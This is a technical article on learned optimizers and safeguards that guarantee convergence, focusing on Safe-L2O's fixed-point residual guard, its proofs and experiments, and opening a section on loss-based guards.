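# Safeguarded learned optimizers with provable convergence guarantees

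## How learned optimizers work and why they can fail

A learned optimizer is an algorithm that minimizes functions using an update rule with trained parameters. Minimizing a function means finding the input at which its value is lowest. Much of machine learning relies on this. Training a neural network, for example, means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, to make a loss function that measures the network's errors as small as possible. People derived the standard algorithms by hand, and mathematicians have proved that several of them reach a solution. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* that many applications repeatedly solve the same type of problem with new but similar data. An update rule tuned to that data can reach a solution in far fewer steps, but there is usually no proof that it will reach one, and on other problems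 it can stall or move further from the solution.

### Gradient descent and its step size

The gradient ∇f(x) collects the slopes of a function f at the point x and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent starts from some guess and repeatedly moves the opposite way:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ)

The user has to choose the step size, or learning rate, α. The one-dimensional bowl f(x) = h·x²/2 shows how this choice affects convergence. The curvature h measures how steep the bowl is, and the gradient is hx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − αh. If α = 1/h, this factor is zero and the algorithm reaches the minimum at x = 0 in one step. If α is smaller, x approaches the minimum gradually from one side. If α is between 1/h and 2/h, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it, and if α is above 2/h, each step ends farther away. The safe range therefore depends on the curvature,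 which users rarely know. In many dimensions, a function has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature limits the step size for all of them.

Modern hand-designed optimizers reduce this problem. Momentum methods average past gradients, Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Muon, a method from 2024, evens out the update to a whole weight matrix. All three still require tuning a step size.

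### Meta-training

A learned optimizer replaces α∇f(xₖ) with the output of a trained function d:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − d(xₖ, ∇f(xₖ); φ)

Here φ stands for the parameters of the rule itself, and d is typically a small neural network, which may also receive running averages of past gradients. Meta-training is the process that sets φ. *Celo* (2025) describes it as two nested problems: in the inner one the current rule optimizes some model on a sampled task, and in the outer one a second algorithm adjusts φ according to how well the inner run went. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Constituting Mathematical Structures for Learning to Optimize*, write the outer loss as

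L(φ) = average over sampled f of [w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + … + w_K f(x_K)]

with hand-picked weights w and a fixed number of steps K, the horizon. A low value of L means that the rule brought the sample functions down quickly within K steps. Step K + 1 does not enter the formula, and neither does any function outside the sampled collection. Most of the trouble below starts there.

K is small because meta-training takes so much computation. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) note in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that it can take thousands of outer updates, each of which runs the entire inner optimization, so researchers settle for horizons of perhaps hundreds of steps, far shorter than real training runs. Backpropagation, the chain-rule method that trains ordinary networks, also produces noisy or exploding outer gradients over long runs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues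 (2026) explain in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that the field has turned to estimators that perturb φ at random and compare the resulting losses over short segments of a run.

### Two origins: LISTA and the LSTM optimizer

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, started from an algorithm that already worked. In sparse coding one has an input vector X, such as a patch of an image, and a dictionary matrix W of basis patterns, and looks for a code Z with few nonzero entries that reconstructs X. Formally, one minimizes ½‖X − WZ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of Z. A classical method called ISTA (iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm) does this by repeating

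Zₖ₊₁ = shrink(AX + SZₖ)

where A and S are matrices computed from the dictionary and the shrink function pulls every entry toward zero, setting the small ones to exactly zero. ISTA converges to the optimal code, as LeCun's NYU page on the method notes, but slowly. Gregor and LeCun laid out a fixed number of these iterations as the layers of a neural network, a technique now called unrolling, and trained A, S and the shrinkage thresholds so that the output came as close as possible to the optimal code. They named the result LISTA, for learned ISTA. On patches of natural images, an accelerated version of ISTA needed 18 iterations to match the error of a single LISTA iteration when the code had 100 entries, and 35 when it had 400.

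In the field's founding paper, Gregor and LeCun explained that LISTA is fast because it only has to work for inputs from the same distribution as its training samples. They also wrote that nothing guarantees convergence to the true code if it runs for more steps than it was trained for. Later work kept running into both limits.

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues replaced the known algorithm with a neural network that outputs all of d. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it can learn something like momentum. The same small LSTM, with two layers of 20 units, updated every parameter of the model being trained and kept a separate state for each. Each inner run lasted 100 steps, and they computed the outer gradient by backpropagating through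 20 steps at a time. They set every weight w to 1, because scoring only the final step would have left the earlier steps without a training signal.

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), an LSTM optimizer beat Adam and three other standard methods, each with a tuned learning rate, on new 10-dimensional quadratic functions and on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). It kept its lead when the run was extended to 200 steps, and when the digit network had 40 hidden units instead of 20 or two hidden layers instead of one. But it no longer generalized when the network's activation function was changed from the sigmoid to the ReLU, although both are common choices. In the paper's published NIPS reviews, one reviewer remarked that nobody knew any theoretical properties of the resulting algorithms.

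### How they fail

Short horizons cause problems even when meta-training itself goes well. Wu and colleagues studied a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, with noisy gradients. Cutting the step size lowers the loss immediately by damping the jitter along the steep directions. Progress along the shallow directions requires large steps over a long time, and its benefit appears only later. An outer loss with a small K therefore favors steps that are too small, an effect they call short-horizon bias. In their experiments on standard image datasets, a 100-step horizon produced learning rates too small by multiple orders of magnitude, and in some runs progress became extremely slow. The bias disappears when the gradients have no noise, or when the curvature and the noise are the same in all directions, but neural network training usually meets neither condition.

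A learned optimizer can also start to increase the loss, which is worse than stalling. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) meta-trained an LSTM optimizer of the 2016 type on 100-step runs, then changed only the length of the run, keeping the same dataset and the same kind of network. The optimizer converged faster than the alternatives at first, but after about 1,000 steps its loss began to climb.

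Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, report that this happens often, and their analysis helps explain why. On a noise-free quadratic with curvature matrix H, a simple learned rule that multiplies the gradient by a trained matrix P turns x into (I − PH)x at each step. The run converges only if every eigenvalue of I − PH has magnitude below 1. Each eigenvalue plays the role that the factor 1 − αh played in the one-dimensional bowl, with one for each direction. If one eigenvalue is 1.01, the error in that direction grows 2.7-fold over 100 steps, which may barely affect the outer loss compared with the gains elsewhere, but it grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps.

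Distribution shift, a difference between the problems an optimizer is used on and those in its meta-training, causes further failures, and the ReLU case shows how small that difference can be. Heaton and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most learned optimizers have little or no convergence guarantee, especially on data unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues describe a more basic problem. Gradient descent stays at a minimum once it reaches one because the gradient there is zero, but a freely trained d need not output zero at that point, so the learned rule can reach the solution and then move away from it.

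A check on learned steps has to allow some that raise the loss. Heaton and colleagues warn that a rule that gets worse for a few steps sometimes reaches a better final answer. Vítků and colleagues saw their LSTM optimizer begin by raising the loss considerably, and they found that it needed this stage.

### A small example

Suppose every meta-training function is 0.4·x²/2 and the rule has a single trained parameter, its step size. The best step size is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The gradient is 0.4x, so the rule moves x by 2.5 × 0.4x = x and reaches the minimum in one step from any starting point. Further meta-training on these functions could not improve it.

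The same rule diverges on x²/2, which has curvature 1 instead of 0.4. The gradient is x, so the update is x → x − 2.5x = −1.5x. Starting from 8, the next three iterates are −12, 18 and −27, and the loss rises from 32 to 72, 162 and 364.5. Any step size above 2 diverges on this function.

The fallback step is a hand-designed update that replaces the learned update when the latter is rejected. In this example, it is gradient descent with a cautious step size of 0.5, which on x²/2 gives x → x/2.

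| Rule | On 0.4·x²/2, from 8 | On x²/2, from 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, step size 2.5 | 0 | −12, 18, −27, … |
| Fallback, step size 0.5 | 6.4, 5.12, 4.096, … | 4, 2, 1, … |

On the original function, the learned rule takes one step to reduce the distance to the minimum to within 1% of its starting value, while the fallback takes 21, so abandoning the learned rule would make optimization much slower. A safeguarded optimizer keeps both rules and adds a guard, a test that chooses between them at every step. Heaton and colleagues test how far the fallback would still move the proposed point, and Vítků and colleagues compare the losses at the points the two rules propose.

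In the toy example, anyone can see from the number 2.5 where the optimizer will fail, but an LSTM's weights contain no such number.

### What a convergence guarantee can promise

A convergence guarantee is a theorem that the iterates approach a solution, or that the gradient approaches zero, under stated assumptions, mostly about the shape of the function.

- A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. It may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, which is a minimum along some directions and a maximum along others.
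- A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph: f(tx + (1−t)y) ≤ t·f(x) + (1−t)·f(y) for all t between 0 and 1. Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex, and theorems about them often promise only a stationary point.
- It is μ-strongly convex, for some μ > 0, if f(x) − (μ/2)‖x‖² is still convex. Such a function curves upward by at least μ in every direction, which rules out flat valleys and leaves exactly one minimizer.
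- It is L-smooth if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For a convex function this caps the curvature at L.

The bowl h·x²/2 is h-strongly convex and h-smooth. Gradient descent with a fixed step size between 0 and 2/L converges to a minimizer of any convex L-smooth function that has one. The fallback's step size of 0.5 therefore guarantees convergence for every L below 4, while the learned step size of 2.5 guarantees it only for L below 0.8.

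Proofs of such theorems often use a Lyapunov function, a quantity V(x) that is zero at the solutions, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For x²/2, one can take V(x) = x². Each fallback step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value, while each step of the learned rule multiplies it by 2.25. Showing that V decreases is not enough to prove that it converges to zero, since the sequence 1 + 1/k always decreases but never falls below 1. The proof must also show that the decreases cannot shrink toward zero while V stays above some positive number.

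Convergence in the limit means that the iterates eventually come arbitrarily close to a solution, but it doesn't bound how many steps this takes. A convergence rate bounds the error after k steps. With step size 1/L on an L-smooth convex function, gradient descent reduces the gap between f(xₖ) and the minimum to at most L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2k), where x* is a minimizer. If the function is also μ-strongly convex, each step multiplies the squared distance to x* by at most 1 − μ/L. An optimizer can satisfy a limit theorem and still make no useful progress in its first million steps, which may be as bad as diverging when computing time is limited.

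Guarantees also differ in which problems they cover. A worst-case guarantee holds for every problem in a stated class, while a statistical guarantee bounds how often a rule fails on new problems from the same distribution as a sample. For example, if the curvature of the bowls is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the learned step size of 2.5 diverges whenever the curvature exceeds 0.8, which is one bowl in eight. So this step size can have no worst-case convergence guarantee on this class, but sample runs are enough to bound its failure rate. That bound applies only to bowls from the same distribution.

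### Learned optimizers in 2025 and 2026

Google made the largest attempt to fix generalization by scale. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) meta-trained one general-purpose optimizer on a very wide range of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip). VeLO needs no tuning, and it was over 16 times faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on more than 14% of its benchmark tasks. However, it must be given the total number of training steps in advance (*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, 2023). According to *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), VeLO also fails to generalize to tasks beyond 600 million parameters.

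Its successors aimed to use less compute. Celo reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours, and μLO (2024) borrowed a scheme for scaling initial weights and step sizes so that a rule learned on narrow networks also works on wide ones. PyLO (2025) packages learned optimizers as drop-in replacements for the standard optimizers in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Celo2 (February 2026) was meta-trained in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8×8-pixel images. Moudgil and colleagues found that it stayed stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than anything in its meta-training, and on an image task run for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest meta-training run.

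Much of that stability comes from limiting what the learned part controls. Celo2 lets the user set the step size, rescales every update to a standard size, applies Muon's matrix operation to it, and uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, for some of the parameters. On a 124-million-parameter language model, its best variant finished with a loss of 3.35588, practically the same as Muon's 3.35636.

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced ELO, a method that addresses the horizon problem in meta-training. They argue that restarting every inner run from scratch devotes most of meta-training to early steps that the rule already handles well. ELO instead often restarts from the lowest-loss point of a previous run. With an aggressive restart schedule, this alone made meta-training unstable, so ELO also trains the rule to imitate Adam or Muon early in meta-training. An ELO-trained Celo2 beat well-tuned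 AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters. Muon was still ahead at 1.3 billion, and the team acknowledges that its optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

Learned optimizers still give uneven results, as a comparison in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) shows. It used 12 tasks that the paper's own optimizer had not seen in meta-training. Compared with Adam at default settings, that optimizer did 5.32% better on average, VeLO 4.46% better and μLO 0.38% better, while Celo2 did 6.01% worse. On one image task, Celo2 reached 16% accuracy, Adam 25% and VeLO 35%. Celo2 performed very well in tests by Moudgil and colleagues, but they tried several learning rates per task, so the lack of tuning here may explain some of the difference.

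*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that skips meta-training and instead has a language-model agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in the main runs, monitor a training run and rewrite the optimizer's code along the way. In one test, the researchers inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the data. The first two lowered accuracy by 50 and 66 points. By then the agent had begun writing a gate that holds back suspicious batches, and after some tuning of the gate, the third stretch lowered accuracy by 12 points and the fourth did not lower it. The agent built this safeguard only after accuracy had fallen, and because it can replace the update rule at any moment, there is no fixed rule to prove a theorem about.

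The divergence at 1,000 steps that Vítků and colleagues saw in 2022 is no longer typical of the best learned optimizers, but the evidence that these optimizers are stable still consists only of successful runs.

### Why this matters for meta-learned agents

A meta-learned agent learns from experience in a way that meta-training produced, just as meta-training produces φ here. A learning rule found by search lacks the derivation that can give a hand-designed rule its proof. It is also hard to interpret. Working out what the recurrent optimizers in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020) did took a separate research effort after training. A meta-learned agent could therefore learn well throughout meta-training but fail on longer or unfamiliar tasks, as the optimizers above did, and inspecting its weights would probably not reveal the problem beforehand.

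## Accepting a learned step only if the fixed-point residual is small enough

Safe-L2O ("L2O" is short for "learning to optimize") runs a learned optimizer on a convex problem with a proof that the run will converge. Heaton and colleagues proposed it in a March 2020 preprint and published a revised version with a stronger theorem at the AAAI conference in 2023. Its guard accepts a learned step if the hand-designed fallback algorithm would move the proposed point only a short distance compared with earlier points. The proof's assumptions concern only the hand-designed algorithm, so it holds even if the learned optimizer's weights are random.

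### Averaged operators

Let T(x) be the point to which the hand-designed algorithm moves x. For gradient descent with step size s,

T(x) = x − s∇f(x)

From here on, α is the guard's tolerance instead of a step size. A fixed point of T is a point x where T(x) = x. The fixed points of gradient descent are the stationary points of f, so minimizing a convex f is the same as finding a fixed point of T.

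An operator is nonexpansive if it never moves two points farther apart, that is, ‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y. This property alone does not make the iterates converge. The map T(x) = −x is nonexpansive and has the fixed point 0, but from 8 it produces −8, 8, −8 and so on forever. Mixing in some of the identity cures this. T is averaged if

T(x) = (1 − ϑ)x + ϑQ(x)

for some nonexpansive Q and some ϑ strictly between 0 and 1, so that each step covers only part of the way to Q(x). By the Krasnosel'skii-Mann theorem, which goes back to two papers from the 1950s, repeated application of an averaged operator converges to a fixed point from any starting point, provided that a fixed point exists.

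The reason is an inequality that holds for every fixed point z:

‖T(x) − z‖² ≤ ‖x − z‖² − ((1 − ϑ)/ϑ)·‖x − T(x)‖²

Each step reduces the squared distance from x to every solution z by at least a constant multiple of the squared step length. This distance cannot be negative, so the squared step lengths have a finite sum and the step lengths converge to zero.

Gradient descent fits this pattern. On a convex L-smooth function, the step of size 2/L, Q(x) = x − (2/L)∇f(x), is nonexpansive. A smaller step size s mixes it with the identity in the proportion ϑ = sL/2:

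x − s∇f(x) = (1 − sL/2)x + (sL/2)(x − (2/L)∇f(x))

So T is averaged whenever s lies between 0 and 2/L. For x²/2, where L = 1, the fallback step size of 0.5 gives ϑ = 1/4 and Q(x) = −x. Then T(x) = ¾x − ¼x = x/2.

Proximal gradient descent handles objectives f + g where f is smooth but g has kinks, as the sum of absolute values in sparse coding does. It takes a gradient step on f to a point v, then moves to the z that minimizes s·g(z) + ½‖z − v‖². For the sum of absolute values, the shrink function computes that minimizer, so proximal gradient descent on the sparse coding problem is ISTA. The T for proximal gradient descent is also averaged when s is below 2/L. Heaton's doctoral dissertation, *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees* (2021), lists nine standard methods with an averaged T, several of them for problems with constraints. Conjugate gradient and the Frank-Wolfe method are outside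 this framework.

### The algorithm

In the preprint, Safe-L2O runs as follows.

1. Choose the learned optimizer, the fallback operator T, a starting point x₁ and a tolerance α with 0 ≤ α < 1.
2. Set the reference value μ₁ = ‖x₁ − T(x₁)‖.
3. At step k, compute the learned proposal yₖ from xₖ.
4. If ‖yₖ − T(yₖ)‖ ≤ αμₖ, accept the proposal: xₖ₊₁ = yₖ.
5. Otherwise take the fallback step: xₖ₊₁ = T(xₖ).
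6. Compute μₖ₊₁ and go back to line 3.

The quantity in line 4 is the fixed-point residual of the proposed point yₖ. The guard uses the residual because it is zero exactly at the solutions and can be computed without knowing them, unlike the distance from yₖ to the solution. With gradient descent as the fallback, the residual equals s‖∇f(yₖ)‖, so the test requires the gradient at the proposed point to be small compared with earlier gradients. The same test works for problems with constraints or nonsmooth objectives, where the gradient alone would be a poor measure of progress.

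The guard adds some computation because it requires evaluating T at every proposal yₖ. If the proposal passes, the method can store T(yₖ) in case the next step is a fallback, but after a rejection it may also have to evaluate T at xₖ.

The guarantee also requires the fallback to converge, so the user has to know enough about L to choose a step size s below 2/L. On a quadratic with curvature 5, even the seemingly cautious step size of 0.5 diverges, because 2/L is 0.4.

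### How the reference value trails behind

Heaton and colleagues compare the proposal's residual with μₖ, which summarizes residuals from earlier in the run. They wanted a test that requires progress only on average, because requiring every proposal to have a smaller residual than the current point would rule out the temporary increases that good learned optimizers sometimes need. The preprint gives five ways to update μₖ. All of them leave it unchanged until a residual passes the test, and then replace it as follows.

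| Rule | New value of μ |
|---|---|
| Geometric | θμ, with θ fixed between 0 and 1 |
| Recent term | the residual that just passed |
| Arithmetic average | the mean of the residuals that have passed so far |
| Moving average | θ times the new residual plus (1 − θ) times μ |
| Recent maximum | the largest of the last m residuals that passed |

The recent-term rule follows progress closely, while the recent maximum allows the residual to rise back toward its highest value in the last m successes. Following progress too closely prevents the learned optimizer from taking steps that temporarily raise the residual, but if μ lags too far, the iterates can oscillate and converge slowly. Heaton and colleagues recommend training the learned optimizer without a guard, then testing several guards on separate validation problems. They found the moving average the most practical.

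With the moving average, an accepted step has a residual of at most αμ, so the new μ is at most [1 − θ(1 − α)]μ. (The preprint's proof gives the factor as θ(1 − α), an algebra error that does not affect the argument.) Most of the experiments used α = 0.99 and θ = 0.25, which makes the factor 0.9975, so in the worst case μ takes 277 accepted steps to halve.

The two versions of the paper differ on when μ may change. In the preprint, a fallback step that brings the residual below αμₖ also lowers μ. In the AAAI version, only a successful learned proposal lowers μ, so μ lags further behind the residual when the decrease comes from fallback steps.

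### Why the method converges

The preprint's theorem assumes that T is averaged, that its fixed points are exactly the solutions, and that at least one solution exists. It also assumes that the residual grows without bound as x goes to infinity, although a remark weakens this to requiring only that the residual stay above some positive number far from the origin. For gradient descent on a convex function, the weaker condition holds exactly when the set of minimizers is bounded.

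Suppose first that the guard accepts only finitely many learned steps. After the last of them, the method runs only the fallback iteration, starting from the point that step produced. The Krasnosel'skii-Mann theorem guarantees that this iteration converges from any starting point, however bad the accepted steps were.

If the guard accepts infinitely many learned steps, the argument goes through the residual:

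1. μₖ tends to zero. Under the recent-term rule, for example, each accepted step multiplies μ by at most α, so after m of them μ is at most αᵐμ₁.
2. Immediately after an accepted step, the residual is at most αμₖ, because that is what the test checks.
3. Fallback steps never raise the residual. T is nonexpansive, so ‖T(x) − T(T(x))‖ ≤ ‖x − T(x)‖. The bound from the last accepted step therefore holds until the next one, and the residual of the whole sequence tends to zero.
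4. A small residual means that a solution is near. Points with a small residual all lie within some large ball, by the growth assumption. Remove from this ball everything within a distance ε of a solution. On what remains, the residual is continuous and never zero, so it has a positive minimum. Once the residual of the iterates has dropped below that minimum, they must be within ε of a solution.

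This works for every ε, so the distance from xₖ to the set of solutions tends to zero. The argument assumes nothing about the learned optimizer except that its accepted steps pass the test. Heaton and colleagues stress that their proof covers only the hybrid, not a learned optimizer running by itself.

### From a set of solutions to a single point

The preprint proves that the iterates approach the set of solutions, but not that they converge to a single solution when there is more than one.

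The function f(x) = ½(|x| − 1)² for |x| > 1, and f(x) = 0 otherwise, is minimized at every point from −1 to 1. Suppose a learned rule halves the distance to this interval and switches sides at each step, producing 2, −1.5, 1.25, −1.125 and so on. With the fallback step size of 0.5, the residuals are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Because each residual is half the previous one, a guard with α = 0.9 and the recent-term rule accepts every step. The iterates get arbitrarily close to the interval but keep jumping between its two ends.

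The AAAI version rules this out by adding the length of the step to the test:

‖yₖ − T(yₖ)‖ + β‖yₖ − xₖ‖ ≤ αμₖ, with β > 0

An accepted step can now be at most αμₖ/β long. The theorem also requires μ to shrink by at least a fixed factor ζ < 1 at every accepted step. Two of the preprint's five rules do not ensure this, the arithmetic average and the recent maximum, and the AAAI paper's list leaves them out. The lengths of the accepted steps are then bounded by a geometric series, and their sum is at most

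αμ₁ / (β(1 − ζ))

The proof in the later appendix by Heaton and colleagues uses this finite sum. Fallback steps never increase the distance to any solution, and a learned step can increase it by at most its own length, so the sequence stays bounded without the growth assumption. If the guard accepts infinitely many learned steps, some subsequence of the points they reach converges to a limit p, and p is a solution because the residual tends to zero. For any ε > 0, the sequence eventually comes within ε/2 of p when the total length of the remaining learned steps is less than ε/2. From then on it stays within ε of p, so the whole sequence converges to p. In the example with the flat interval, every jump is longer than 2, so the guard rejects all jumps once μ falls below 2β/α, and the fallback converges to a single point.

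Any positive β is enough, but the bound gets worse as β shrinks. With α = ζ = 0.9 and μ₁ = 4, the learned steps can cover a total distance of 360 if β = 0.1, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ if β = 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Heaton and colleagues argue that because β can be arbitrarily small, they may as well set it to zero in their experiments, where the iterates still approach the solution set. That is reasonable in practice, but it means the experiments did not use the term that the stronger theorem depends on.

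### A run that converges slowly

For the function x²/2 again, the learned step gives −1.5x and the fallback gives x/2. The residual of a point x is |x|/2. We use the recent-term rule in its AAAI form with α = 0.9 and β = 0, and start from 8 with the preprint's reference value μ₁ = 4.

| Current x | Limit 0.9μ | Learned proposal | Its residual | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.6 | −12 | 6 | 4 (fallback) |
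| 4 | 3.6 | −6 | 3 | −6 (learned) |
| −6 | 2.7 | 9 | 4.5 | −3 (fallback) |
| −3 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 (learned) |
| 4.5 | 2.025 | −6.75 | 3.375 | 2.25 (fallback) |

The learned rule would diverge by itself, but the guarded method converges, as the theorem guarantees. However, each fallback step lowers the residual so far below the limit that the method accepts the next learned step, which undoes much of the progress. The error is multiplied by 0.75 every two steps, whereas two fallback steps would multiply it by 0.25. The fallback alone brings the error below 1% of its starting value in 7 steps. The guarded method first does so after 29 steps, and its error then briefly rises above 1% again.

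Both theorems guarantee convergence but give no rate, so they allow the safeguarded method to converge more slowly than the fallback alone.

A stricter tolerance of α = 0.7 helps here. The guard then accepts a learned step only after two fallback steps, and the error falls to 0.375 times its size every three steps. The preprint's rule for μ helps more. It lowers μ to 2 right after the first fallback step, so the learned step to −6, which has a residual of 3, fails the test. The guard also rejects every later learned step, and the run becomes 8, 4, 2, 1. The AAAI version's starting value makes the beginning worse. It sets μ₁ so high that the first learned step always passes, and the run becomes 8, −12, −6, 9, 4.5.

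The guard accepts slow learned rules even more readily than divergent ones. Suppose short-horizon bias in meta-training produces a step size of 0.01 instead of 2.5. On x²/2, each proposal is then 0.99x. With α = 0.99 and the recent-term rule, every proposal just passes, the fallback never runs, and it takes 459 steps to reduce the distance to the minimum to 1% of its starting value.

### Experiments

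Heaton and colleagues tested the AAAI version with four learned optimizers, all derived from classical algorithms. The task in each case was to recover a hidden sparse vector x* from measurements d = Ax*, usually with noise, for either a fixed dictionary A or a family of dictionaries. Three of the optimizers minimized the sparse coding objective, which statisticians call LASSO, with a weight τ on its penalty term.

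- ALISTA is a slimmed-down LISTA with only two trained numbers per iteration, a step size and a threshold. The dictionary had 250 rows and 500 columns of random Gaussian numbers. There were 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, with τ = 0.001.
- For image denoising, the team used a version of LISTA that trains a whole 256×512 matrix in each of its 20 layers, about 2.6 million parameters in total. It learned from 50,000 patches of 16×16 pixels, cut from 200 photographs, and the test image consisted of 1,024 patches.
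- Linearized ADMM is a method that splits a problem into simpler parts and solves them in alternation. The team trained a learned version of it, again with 250×500 dictionaries, on an objective that replaces the squared error with a sum of absolute errors.
- Ada-LISTA receives the dictionary as an input, so the dictionary can change from problem to problem. Here each one was a random reordering of the columns of the same 50×70 matrix. There were 20,000 training problems.

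The team then changed the data but kept the trained weights fixed. The reported settings for these tests were α = 0.99 and the moving-average rule with θ = 0.25, or θ = 0.75 for linearized ADMM.

| Learned optimizer | Training data | Shifted data | When the guard rejected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALISTA | 10% of the entries of x* nonzero | 20% nonzero, and larger | only at steps 2, 7 and 12 |
| LISTA | Gaussian noise | salt-and-pepper noise of 70% density | intermittently after step 2 |
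| Linearized ADMM | as for ALISTA, with sparse noise | as for ALISTA, with denser noise | about 10% of the time at step 4 and 30% at step 5 |
| Ada-LISTA | 6 nonzero entries | 10 nonzero entries, and larger | intermittently after step 7 |

On the training distribution, the guard never rejected a step in these experiments, so the guarded and unguarded optimizers produced identical iterates. Both cut computation by at least a factor of ten compared with the classical algorithms. On the shifted data, the unguarded optimizers diverged while the guarded ones converged. The ALISTA result is perhaps the most encouraging, because rejections at just three steps were enough to make a diverging run converge.

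The safeguard isn't always needed under distribution shift. In a further test in the preprint, Heaton and colleagues used a nonnegative least-squares problem with a fixed 500×250 matrix. They trained on solutions drawn from one distribution and tested on much larger ones, and the safeguard rejected no learned steps. They attribute this to the absence of a penalty term, which let the learned optimizer find very efficient updates for that matrix.

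The experiments barely test the harder half of the proof, though. A network with 20 trained layers can propose only 20 learned steps, and the team ran the fallback alone after that. The guard could therefore accept only finitely many learned steps, and convergence followed directly from the Krasnosel'skii-Mann theorem. For the same reason, 20 unguarded layers followed by ISTA would also have converged. The guard contributed a good starting point for the fallback, which can save a great many iterations, but the theorem does not cover speed.

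To limit the influence of outliers, the team measured error as the average gap to the optimum over all test problems, divided by the average optimal value. The curves therefore show the guarded method's average performance, and a few very slow runs could be hard to notice in them.

### Is the guard too conservative?

Optimization researchers guarded fast but unreliable steps for years before anyone trained the steps, and their methods suggest that a guard like this can preserve much of a learned optimizer's speed. *SuperMann* (Themelis and Patrinos, 2016) combines an averaged fallback iteration with Newton-type steps, which use estimates of curvature and are very fast near a solution but can fail far from one. The method converges for any nonexpansive operator that has a fixed point. Under further conditions it also converges superlinearly, meaning that the ratio of each error to the previous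 one tends to zero, which would not happen if the guard kept blocking good steps. These conditions do not require the solution to be isolated.

Anderson acceleration, a method from 1965, extrapolates from several past iterates to estimate where the sequence is heading. It often works very well, but it can stagnate or become unstable, as *A smoothing Anderson acceleration algorithm for nonsmooth fixed point problems* (2024) notes. In *Globally Convergent Type-I Anderson Acceleration for Non-Smooth Fixed-Point Iterations*, Zhang, O'Donoghue and Boyd (2018) added safeguarding steps, a regularization term and a check for when to restart. Theirs was the first version of the method proven to converge from any starting point assuming only that the operator is nonexpansive. Safe-L2O applies the same idea to steps from a trained network. The main differences are in the assumptions and the reference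 value. SuperMann's test uses the current residual plus a term from a sequence with a finite sum, while Safe-L2O's μ depends on how earlier proposals performed.

Safe-L2O rejected no learned steps on the training distribution, which is the best direct evidence that it is not too conservative. But those tests used unrolled versions of classical algorithms, which probably tend to reduce the residual anyway. An LSTM optimizer that has to raise the loss considerably at first, like the one Vítků and colleagues trained, could have its steps rejected much more often. With the preprint's μ₁, even the first step has to lower the residual.

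The user can loosen this by choosing a larger μ₁, since the proof works for any finite value. Under the geometric rule, setting μ₁ to a thousand times the initial residual allows a long series of early increases in the residual and still guarantees convergence. However, it may also let a bad learned optimizer move far from the solution before the guard stops it. In the runs on x²/2, the guard was already too permissive.

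The restriction to convex problems is harder to get around. On the loss of a neural network, the gradient step is generally not an averaged operator, so fallback steps can raise the residual, which breaks the third step of the proof. The test also needs an exact residual, whereas large-scale training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data. Heaton and colleagues leave stochastic problems to future work. Vítků and colleagues compared Safe-L2O with their own loss-based guard, which requires less computation.

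## Choosing between the learned and the fallback step by their losses

Loss-Guarded L2O computes both the learned step and the fallback step from the current point and moves to whichever new point has the lower loss. Vítků and colleagues presented it at ICML in 2022 as a simpler alternative to the residual guard, intended for neural networks rather than convex problems. When the losses are exact, each step ends at a loss no higher than the fallback step's, so the convergence proof is only a few lines long. But accurate losses take a lot of computation for a neural network, and most of the method's practical problems come from estimating them.

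### One comparison per step

The basic algorithm assumes exact losses and gradients. At each point xₖ it computes two candidates:

- yₖ, the learned optimizer's proposal
- zₖ = xₖ − λ∇f(xₖ), the gradient descent step

The guard chooses yₖ if f(yₖ) < f(zₖ) and zₖ otherwise. It has no tolerance to set and keeps no record of earlier steps.

On x²/2, the learned rule moves x to −1.5x and the fallback moves it to x/2. Starting from 8, the guard first compares a loss of 72 at −12 with a loss of 8 at 4. The learned step's loss is nine times the fallback's from any starting point, so the guard always rejects it and the run goes 8, 4, 2, 1. The guard also rejects the overly cautious rule that moves x to 0.99x, which the residual guard accepted at every step. On the original function, 0.4·x²/2, it accepts the learned jump to the minimum.

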